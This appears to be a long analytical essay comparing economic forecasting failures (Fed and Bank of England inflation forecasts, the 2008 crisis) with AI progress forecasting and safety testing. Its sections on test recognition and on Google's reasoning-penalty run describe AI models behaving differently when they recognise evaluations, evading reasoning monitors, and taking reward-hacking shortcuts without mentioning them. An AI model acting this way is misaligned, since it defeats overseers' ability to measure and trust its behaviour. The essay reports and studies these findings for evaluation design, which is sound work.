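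The most worrying possibility for inflation was that people would stop expecting it to be about 2%. According to Peneva and colleagues, some measures of long-term expectations in the United States rose modestly between 2020 and 2022 but generally stayed within the range of the previous two decades. Inflation also fell with only a half-point rise in US unemployment. In the worked example, a 4.5-point fall in inflation requires about three years of 8% unemployment if people expect last year's rate. Recovering supply also helped lower inflation, so this is not a clean test, but the small rise in unemployment is hard to reconcile with expectations that simply followed past inflation.

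The Fed staff argue that persistent shocks shifted the Phillips curve upwards, so that inflation was higher at any given rate of unemployment, and that the shift faded as supply recovered. They see no strong evidence that the inflation process fundamentally changed. They also cite research showing that the distribution of individual price changes since May 2023 has been similar to that between 1995 and 2020.

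Of the three causes, an outside shift fits best, but "structural break" is too strong a term if the change was temporary. Whether the change will last hardly matters for a year-ahead forecast while the shift is under way, but it matters a great deal afterwards, because a forecaster who has rebuilt the model around high inflation will then overpredict inflation.

The answer is still uncertain, because an upward shift in the curve while unemployment is low produces much the same data as a steeper curve would. The staff have raised their own estimate of trend inflation from 1.7% to 2%, but they expect statistical methods to take years to show whether the trend really changed. The case for a change in behaviour is somewhat stronger in Britain. Hendry and Muellbauer argue that workers pay little attention to inflation when it is low, because ignoring it costs them little, and push harder for compensation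 when it is high. By their estimate, wages in 2022 made up for about 90% of the previous year's inflation.

The Fed staff used something like Hendry's remedy. As the errors continued in 2021 and 2022, they allowed the part of inflation that their model couldn't explain to persist for longer in the forecast. In December 2021 they also let their estimate of the trend rise in response to actual inflation, which added at most about half a point to the projection. These adjustments helped, but the staff still forecast too little inflation until late 2022. The shocks continued, and the staff had no similar episode from which to judge how large the adjustments should be.

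In recommendations reproduced in Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data*, Bernanke advised the Bank of England not to assume that long-term expectations are always well anchored. He also warned that repeated small adjustments can hide "unrecognised changes in the structure of the economy", and asked staff to discuss regularly with the MPC whether the key assumptions needed a larger change.

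### Do AI models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Safety tests also rely on a relation between what a model does in the test and what it will do in use. That relation may fail if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it.

AI models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports on the model's safety testing, found that the model showed more signs of recognizing evaluations. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The same month, in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor described using AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves well, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds of test, often because the setting looked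 fake or the task looked like a trap.

The ability to tell the two apart is more worrying than a general suspicion of being tested, because a model that can pick out the alignment tests could behave well only in those. A model with just the general suspicion would have to behave well in any task that might be a test.

This could mislead a monitor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the measured rate is 8.4%. If a later version recognises four-fifths of them, the measured rate falls to 3.6%. Misbehaviour would seem to have more than halved, but the rate in real use would still be 10%.

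Neither the system card's finding about awareness nor the METR note shows that this is happening. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. The comparison with Lucas is also loose, because his households changed their behaviour for their own benefit, while a model might behave differently in tests because they resemble its training tasks. But whatever the reason for the difference, a monitor would have the same problem, since the test result would no longer predict behaviour in use.

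Testers could adapt the check that Hendry and Muellbauer recommend by giving a model several versions of the same task, from obviously artificial to very realistic, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. This would be more informative than comparing runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, because those runs may differ in other ways and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

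### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour, often with the help of other models. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to this written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get credit for a task without doing it properly. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

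Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the training was working. Similarly, under the British penalty on bank deposits, the measured quantity fell partly because the activity moved to where nobody was measuring it. Google cites the training case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This is one accidental run at one company, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. Still, it is more direct evidence of Goodhart's law than economists usually get. The law may also take effect faster in AI training than in banking. Bankers had to notice the rule and find a way around it, while training repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever earns a better score, including any way around the rule.

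The evidence from public benchmarks is less clear. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, tested four measures of AI progress in April 2026 and found that progress had sped up on three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, some of the acceleration on the other measures may be limited to the kinds of work developers trained for. That would still be real progress, but dangerous abilities might not all be improving as fast.

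METR also found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular software benchmark. Heavy training on this type of task may have widened the gap between passing the tests and writing acceptable code. But the automated tests never measured everything that maintainers care about, so the gap alone doesn't show that targeting the benchmark made it a worse measure.

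To find out, monitors could keep some tests private and compare scores on them with scores on public tests. If public scores rise much faster than private scores after developers start training for the public tests, the public scores have probably become less informative.

### What does a missed change in trend cost?

Much AI forecasting consists of extending an exponential trend, and small errors in its speed compound quickly. If forecasters expect a quantity to double every d months and it actually doubles every a months, then after T months the ratio of the outcome to the forecast is

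outcome / forecast = 2^(T/a − T/d)

If forecasters expect a quantity to double every 7 months but it doubles every 4, after a year it will be 8 times its starting value instead of 3.3 times. That is 2.4 times the forecast, and after two years the quantity will be 5.9 times the forecast.

A developer may care more about the lost time. If new safeguards are needed once the quantity reaches 8 times its present value, the forecast allows 21 months to build them, but the developer has only 12. An 18-month plan would have seemed to leave three months to spare and would finish six months late.

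The growth rate of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time, has changed by at least this much. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the figures, METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months. METR noted at the time that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every 3 to 5 months, but it had only six data points for the faster trend. Its later update put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

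METR was right to be cautious about six data points, but that caution is not a good reason to plan only for the slower trend. It could have been reasonable to keep 7 months as the central estimate and still ask whether safeguards would be ready if the faster trend were real.

The size of a break is hard to measure even in hindsight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in Epoch's own capabilities index starting in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons starting in October 2024. The commentary estimates that time horizons have recently improved twice as fast as before, on a log scale. The estimate depends on which models an analyst includes and where the analyst allows the fitted line to change slope.

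An industry-wide trend can also hide what happened at individual companies. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. One explanation is that AI had begun to speed up the company's own research, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). nostalgebraist suggests another explanation, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) later than OpenAI did. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because a new training method may change the pace only once, while AI that helps build better AI could keep raising it.

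### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A more recent break concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure how well it does this by its loss:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. For example, the loss is 0.69 if every p is 0.5, and 0.51 if every p is 0.6. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

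The first of several possible explanations is a measurement problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord fears the bend may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and that the figures may not account for a change in how newer models divide text into tokens.

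Another possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is plausible, partly because OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the fast decline in loss may soon end. Over the next two years, loss would fall by 0.31 at the new rate but only 0.04 at the old one. The data since February aren't enough to tell which rate will hold, so a forecaster has to choose one or plan for both.

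The trends in general measures of capability did not bend in the same way in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a model could be much better at predicting text yet make less use of the extra reasoning that raises test scores.

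The reverse happened earlier. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but its models became far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from the later stages of training, so somebody who watched only pretraining loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point about his company's models. He was answering a proposal by his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, since it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of his figures. Three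 successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 against GPT-4.5's 137, despite having a worse loss. The test settings varied, so small differences mean little, but a 12-point gap is harder to dismiss.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has risks of its own. This warning is probably the closest AI equivalent of Lucas's argument. The known relation between loss and capability comes from years when nobody limited loss. Under a limit, developers would train their models differently, and the relation would change.

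### Can the law still rely on training compute?

The compute thresholds in AI law depend on the relation between compute and capability, which has been changing for years. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that the main efforts to regulate frontier AI assumed that developers would get more advanced models through larger pretraining runs. He saw growing evidence that this approach was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer when they answer. Pretraining has since started improving again, at least at OpenAI, so claims that it had hit a limit were premature, but the link between compute and capability has weakened further.

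Kaplan's post contains the best evidence of this. Radar Digital reports that he disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports an Anthropic employee's clarification that the figure includes later training as well as pretraining.

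A model below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations falls outside the law's definition of a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic may still have duties under the law, because "most" means that its largest models could exceed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, says they probably do. The European threshold of 10²⁵ is ten times lower and should cover more of these models. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities, so the law doesn't rely on compute alone if compute becomes a worse guide.

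None of this suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation, but a company that did so would produce similar figures, so regulators would need other evidence to tell the difference. Models should cluster just below the threshold if developers are gaming it. If the cause is instead better algorithms, the compute needed for a given level of ability should also fall at companies that no threshold affects.

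A fixed compute threshold can become outdated quickly. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute. If efficiency tripled every year, a level of ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and less than the European threshold in just over two years. Regulators could lower the thresholds to match, but they would first have to estimate how fast efficiency was improving, and each year more developers would be able to afford to train a model above the threshold. Many proposals for international agreements would also have inspectors verify compute. backslashN fears that dangerous models may soon need so little of it that a country could train one on computers nobody is monitoring. How soon depends on which abilities are dangerous and how much compute they require, neither of which can be determined from the number of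 operations used in training.

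## Why did forecasters keep missing in the same direction?

Fed staff forecast too little inflation from the spring of 2021 until late 2022. They kept raising their forecasts, but inflation still came in higher than they predicted. A relation that breaks down in a model can explain one wrong forecast, but it doesn't explain a long run of misses in the same direction well, because forecasters see each error and can allow for it next time. The staff's model was part of the problem, and so was how slowly they moved away from it.

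### The Fed staff's forecasts from March 2021 to December 2022

When the staff prepared their March 2021 forecast, core prices had risen by only 1.5% over the latest 12 months. According to Peneva and colleagues, the staff expected a boom, with GDP growing by 6.5% that year and unemployment falling below 3% by the end of 2022. They allowed for shortages as the economy reopened and for a steeper Phillips curve at very low unemployment, but expected both to have modest effects. Recent history supported that expectation. For decades, swings in energy prices had hardly affected US core inflation, and the disruption from Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami had only a small, brief effect.

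By the July forecast, core inflation had reached 3.5%, and over the latest three months prices had risen at an annual rate of nearly 6.7%. Cars and travel accounted for more than 70% of the acceleration since March. A shortage of computer chips was holding back car production, hotels and airlines were reversing their 2020 price cuts, and a freeze in Texas had made plastics more expensive. None of this looked likely to last, so the staff forecast that core inflation would fall to 3.1% by the end of the year.

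In October the data seemed to prove the staff right. Core prices had risen by about 0.25% a month over the summer (about 3% a year), down from 0.55% a month in the spring (about 7% a year). The staff suspected that a new wave of Covid had caused part of the slowdown, and they could see that ports were congested and many workers had not returned. They raised their 2021 inflation forecast by nearly half a percentage point, to 4.0%, a large revision in normal times. But they thought the worst of the inflation was over and that easing shortages would pull it down slightly in 2022 and 2023.

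This last assumption made the staff slow to revise their forecast. If a shortage makes cars more expensive and prices fall back when it ends, inflation is unusually high in the first year and unusually low in the second. Under this assumption, a surprisingly high figure for 2021 is no reason to expect more inflation in 2022, and may even be a reason to expect less. The staff dropped the assumption as the errors continued.

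The next inflation figures, in mid-November, were high again. Price rises had also spread well beyond cars and travel, and in a December briefing the staff described inflation as "high, broad, and stubborn". In January 2022 the staff raised their forecast of core inflation for the year to 2.8%. In March they raised it to 3.8%, after another high reading, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a decision to give more weight to a model based on market rents. Core inflation turned out to be 4.7%. The forecasts stopped being too low only towards the end of 2022, when goods prices were rising more slowly and supply chains were recovering. The errors of 2023 and 2024 were smaller and roughly cancelled out.

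Most of these judgements are easy to defend individually, since the chip shortage and the port congestion did end. But a forecaster who expects every shock to fade within six months will keep being surprised if a new one arrives every three months. By January 2022 the staff had seen several temporary shocks in a row. A separate forecast of how many more to expect might have helped them more than a better account of each shock.

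### The staff's adverse scenario was too mild

The staff did warn that inflation could be higher than they expected. In December 2020 they described the mix of supply and demand pressures as "unprecedented" and included a scenario in which those pressures were stronger. By July 2021 they judged that the risks to their inflation forecast were mostly on the upside.

In March 2021, the staff worked out a scenario in which inflationary pressure was much greater and people stopped expecting inflation to stay near the target. Total inflation at the end of 2022 was 2.4% in that scenario, but 6% in reality. Peneva and her co-authors accept that the staff were "insufficiently aggressive" in designing such scenarios.

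The staff had the direction of the risk right in the March scenario, but the scenario implied that even a bad outcome would put inflation less than half a point above target. A policymaker could reasonably have found that reassuring, and it gave the Fed little reason to prepare. The scenario may have been so mild because it relied on much the same relations as the baseline. In the illustrative Phillips curve used earlier, a labour market one point tighter eventually adds 0.2 points to inflation, so adding 4 points would require unemployment to be 20 points below its sustainable rate. A scenario built on that equation could include a tight labour market and still produce very little inflation.

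### Testing for bias

The simplest test for one-sided errors is to average them, keeping their plus and minus signs. If the average is close to zero, the forecasts were too high about as much as they were too low. If it isn't, statisticians call the forecasts biased, whether or not anyone intended the bias.

On this test, the Bank of England found that its two-year-ahead inflation forecasts were too low by an average of 1.6 percentage points over 2015–25. The average error was only 0.1 points in 2015–19, so the bias came from the later years. An average can also hide a change of direction. Two-year-ahead wage forecasts were 0.8 points too high in 2015–19, but later ones were so far below the outcome that the average for the whole period was 1.1 points too low.

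The Bank's unemployment forecasts are a better example of a lasting bias. Unemployment was lower than forecast, on average, at every horizon the Bank tested over 2015–25, and a review in 2015 had already found the same problem. In 2015–19 the two-year-ahead forecasts were 0.8 points too high, so this was not just an effect of the pandemic. Since the end of 2024, though, unemployment has been higher than the Bank expected.

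### Testing for slow updating

A forecaster can be unlucky and biased over some period without being slow to learn. Economists therefore also test for efficiency, which means making full use of the information available when the forecast was made. One version resembles the earlier test on the Bank's wage forecasts, but it uses the forecaster's latest revision, r, to predict the error that is left:

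e = a + b·r + u

As before, b should be zero if the forecaster used the information fully. Suppose the evidence justifies a change of 2 points, but the forecaster moves only a share g of the way. The revision is then 2g and the remaining error, on average, is 2(1 − g), so

b = (1 − g) / g

A forecaster who always makes only half the warranted revision has a b of 1, because after revising by one point, they still have one point to go. One who makes 80% of the warranted revision has a b of 0.25. A negative b means the forecaster overreacts.

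Related tests check whether past revisions predict later ones. If forecasters can predict that they will raise the forecast next quarter, they should raise it now.

The Bank's unemployment forecasts failed most of these tests, but its inflation forecasts did better. Revisions to the inflation forecasts did not significantly predict the errors that followed, so the tests don't show that the Bank was slow to update them, even though they were badly biased after the pandemic. The revision test could easily have missed a moderate delay, however, because a decade contains few independent two-year periods.

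Bernanke's warning about repeated small adjustments concerns the same kind of delay. Suppose the evidence justifies raising a forecast by 3 points, but the forecaster closes only 25% of the remaining gap each quarter. The first four revisions are about 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32 points. Each looks like a sensible response to the latest data, but after a year the forecast is still almost a point too low, and nobody has had to ask whether the economy has changed. The process encourages this if people have to justify changes to the previous forecast but not its level.

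### Fed policymakers started near 2% and moved slowly

Fed policymakers' inflation projections have missed in the same direction for years at a time. The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) compares the projections with the first published figures for each year. They were almost always too high from 2012 to 2020 and almost always too low from 2021 to 2023. The first projection for a given year was always close to 2%. Policymakers then lowered it by an average of 0.54 percentage points in the earlier period and raised it by an average of 2.57 points in the later one.

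The San Francisco Fed also found that the total revision to a projection helped predict the remaining error, and concluded that policymakers had adjusted too slowly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the revision and the error for any one year always add up to the same number. If the first forecast is 2% and inflation turns out to be 5%, a forecast revised to 3% has a total revision of 1 point and an error of 2, while one revised to 4% has a revision of 2 and an error of 1. Larger revisions would therefore go with smaller errors even if the forecaster had used every new figure perfectly.

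A more useful question is whether successive revisions went in the same direction. In *The Fed*, the economist Mickey Levy (2023) collected the policymakers' median projections. The table shows his figures for core inflation, in per cent, with the outcomes that Gourio and Sarma report.

| Date of projection | Latest core inflation | Projection for 2022 | Projection for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
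| March 2021 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| June 2021 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| September 2021 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| December 2021 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| March 2022 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| June 2022 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| September 2022 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| December 2022 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Outcome | – | 4.7 | 3.1 |

Between March and June 2021, the latest reading for core inflation rose by 1.5 points, while the projection for 2022 rose by 0.1 points. Policymakers raised that projection eight times in a row. If each revision had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of eight in the same direction would be 1 in 128. By December 2022 their projections were too high, at least for 2023, when core inflation came in 0.4 points lower than projected.

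Levy, a critic of the Fed, suggests several reasons for the slow start. Each policymaker makes a projection on the assumption that the Fed will follow the policy they consider right, so the figures naturally return to 2%. Policymakers may also have feared that projecting high inflation would lead the public to expect it. And a regional Fed president who projected 5% inflation in June 2021 might have lost influence with colleagues. The first reason follows directly from how the Fed produces the projections, but the other two are guesses about motives. Private forecasters, who had no policy to defend, were no quicker. Gourio and Sarma report that in two surveys late in 2021, professional forecasters expected core inflation of 2.3% and 2.5% for 2022, slightly below the policymakers' 2.7%.

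### Could it have been bad luck?

A run of shocks that all push the same way will make even a perfect forecaster look biased in hindsight. The Bank of England makes this point about its own results and notes that the statistical models it tested had a similar bias after 2020.

The forecasts also cover overlapping periods. Someone who forecasts inflation two years ahead every quarter has made eight forecasts by the time the first can be checked. A single unforeseeable event, such as the invasion of Ukraine, can make all eight too low. Eight errors in the same direction are then much weaker evidence of bias than eight independent errors would be.

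Revisions are better evidence than errors of whether forecasters responded too slowly, because a forecaster can't foresee a shock but can respond fully once it arrives. The eight upward revisions still don't prove that forecasters were slow, since new shocks kept arriving and some of the revisions responded to events that happened after the previous projection. The 1-in-128 figure also overstates the evidence, because people study the projections for 2022 as a result of that year's surge in inflation.

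Bad luck alone is harder to accept as an explanation for both periods, because it would have to run one way for most of nine years and then the other way for three. The San Francisco Fed cites evidence of persistent downward shocks before the pandemic, but forecasters who see such shocks persist should eventually start from a figure below 2%, and the policymakers didn't. Their starting point was probably part of the problem, along with some very bad luck in 2021 and 2022.

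### How have AI forecasts done?

AI forecasts have also mostly been too low in recent years. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took between six and eighteen.

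Todd scored his own forecasts too. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year early. Most other forecasters had predicted even lower scores on both. He did better on METR's time horizon for an 80% success rate. Most forecasters expected it to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of 6 hours looked on track in October.

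The biggest miss was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

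Older forecasts show the same pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But both underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* reports that the experts also expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works well for elections and wars. In a field that is speeding up, this method may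 have the same drawback as starting every inflation projection near 2%.

Some of the misses had simpler causes. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that asked people to predict the best score by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The organisers told respondents the record was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Todd says he also misjudged what a given rise in a benchmark score means. On the curve that progress tends to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

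### Forecasts that were too bullish

Not everyone expected too little progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen a reasonably strong case for very fast progress in 2025, fast enough for METR's time horizon to reach 8 hours by August. The horizon did not reach 8 hours, but he found that it was doubling about every 135 days, compared with a historical average of about 210, so progress had sped up by roughly half.

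*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI starts to take over AI research within about two years. Events have moved more slowly, at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace according to an assessment in April 2026 and 70–90% according to another in August. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant the scenario to show the path they thought most likely, but their median dates were somewhat later, so its pace is not quite a test of their forecasts. The scenario was too slow on revenue. It gives the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion that month. Todd's own median forecast, revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may be too high.

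Open Philanthropy's 2023 analysis of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus cites a 2021 study of 64 resolved questions. In contrast to Todd's later evidence, that study found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. If they did, forecasters have not always been as pessimistic about AI progress as they were in later forecasts.

Recent forecasts of AI's forecasting ability are still unresolved. In a survey reported in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on that benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI and top human forecasters were statistically indistinguishable on it. In a separate contest that summer, ten professionals still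 finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the gap was far too small to rule out chance. Even the superforecasters, who gave the earliest date, may have been too cautious.

The argument about bad luck applies to AI as well, because the benchmark misses are not independent. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or fade, and he often forecast something halfway between. That is sensible if both are equally likely, but in either case the forecasts will miss in the same direction on every benchmark that the trend affects. A dozen forecasts that were too low may therefore reflect a single mistaken judgement, which Todd says he had corrected by the end of 2025. Forecasts that still assumed a slowdown after that are better evidence of slow updating.

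### Did past revisions predict later ones?

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, regularly publishes updates to its forecasts, so outsiders can check whether its revisions run in one direction. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave new dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

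In August, the forecasters said they felt "somewhat more confident", partly because three forecasting methods gave similar dates. Less than three months later, they made a much bigger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

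They now all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They estimate that AI's contribution to the speed of research is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though progress on other measures had been slower than the scenario predicted.

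The group's April 2026 update brought its dates forward, and so did the next two. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would still go the same way a quarter of the time. The group had also pushed its dates back before April, and it subtitled the April post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" These three revisions are therefore much weaker evidence of slow updating than the Fed's eight.

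The November revision could also be an overreaction. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and the forecasters published quickly and could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong. Nobody can calculate the forecast error yet because the predicted date is still in the future. Tests on revisions can be run before the outcome is known, which makes them useful for forecasts of harmful events that may be years away or may never happen. However, they require forecasters to keep asking exactly the same question. The AI Futures Project's August post focused on automated coders and its November post on automated researchers, so their headline dates can't be compared directly.

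## How did institutions rich in data miss the danger?

In 2021 and 2022, central banks watched inflation rise in their own monthly figures and were slow to believe it would last. Before the 2008 financial crisis, much of the danger was outside the figures they watched. The Fed followed thousands of economic series, including output, employment, prices, house building and the accounts of regulated banks. It had far less information on the short-term loans that financed firms outside the banking system, on who would bear the losses from bad mortgages, and on which firms would bring down others if they failed.

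US house prices peaked in 2006. By mid-2007 more borrowers with poor credit records were defaulting on their mortgages, and lenders began to avoid any firm that might own securities backed by those loans. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and the worst recession since the 1930s followed.

An institution can miss a danger because nobody collects the relevant data, because someone else holds the data, or because the data have become less reliable. It can also interpret good data through the wrong framework. Post-mortems of the 2008 financial crisis include examples of nearly all of these failures, which have different remedies.

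### How large was the miss?

Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, reviewed the forecasts of his colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In October 2007 they expected the US economy to grow by 2.6% in 2008. According to the figures available in 2011, it shrank by 3.3%, an error of 5.9 percentage points. Based on errors from 1986 to 2006, growth could be expected to fall within 1.3 points of the forecast 70% of the time. Unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 points higher than the staff had forecast in April 2008, which meant more than 6 million extra people out of work. Their inflation forecasts were about as accurate as usual.

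Potter notes that if past errors had followed a normal distribution, the unemployment miss would have been six standard deviations. A miss that large should happen about twice in a billion forecasts, so the distribution was almost certainly wrong. The past errors came from the "Great Moderation", two decades of long expansions and mild recessions. If the true standard deviation had been twice as large, the same miss would have been three standard deviations, which has about a 1 in 370 chance of happening. In *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, Ng and Tambalotti (2012) set out to measure how much those calm years contributed to making the recession look nearly impossible.

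The New York staff thought growth was more likely to fall short of expectations than to exceed them, and they seem to have taken the risk of a severe downturn more seriously than private forecasters did. But until autumn 2008 they put the chance of a recession as deep as the actual one below 15%. The Harvard economist Robert Barro, who advised the bank, then pointed out that US share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that suffered depressions. Share prices were public, but the staff's calculation had left out their relation to depressions. Including it raised the chance to about 50%.

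Some of the data on current conditions was also misleading. According to Truthdig's *Records Show Federal Reserve Wildly Misunderstood Crisis*, the government first estimated that the economy had grown in the first half of 2008, because statisticians had assumed that trends such as the pace of business creation were continuing. In most years this assumption is a reasonable way to fill gaps in the data, but it hides turning points.

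### What did nobody measure?

Regulated banks sent the Fed detailed accounts every quarter. But by 2007, investment banks, money market funds and specially created companies were also doing much of what banks do, borrowing for short periods and lending for long ones. Economists call this shadow banking. The Levy Institute's *Lending Blind* (2015) uses the transcripts of the Fed's 2008 policy meetings to argue that policymakers understood neither this system nor how closely the regulated banks depended on it.

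Much of the borrowing took the form of repos, or repurchase agreements. A firm sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. In effect it has taken out a loan with the security as collateral. The lender protects itself by lending less than the security is worth, and the difference is the "haircut". With a haircut of h, securities worth V raise

cash = V(1 − h)

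If the haircut goes from zero to 50%, a firm that has borrowed against $100 billion of securities must find $50 billion or sell some of them. Forced sales push down prices, and lenders then ask for bigger haircuts.

*Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) used figures from a private dealer and found that average haircuts on one group of securities rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. *Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) pieced together the repo lending of money market funds and found much smaller changes in haircuts. The studies probably disagree because they cover different parts of the market, and six years after the crisis economists still couldn't say how large the run had been.

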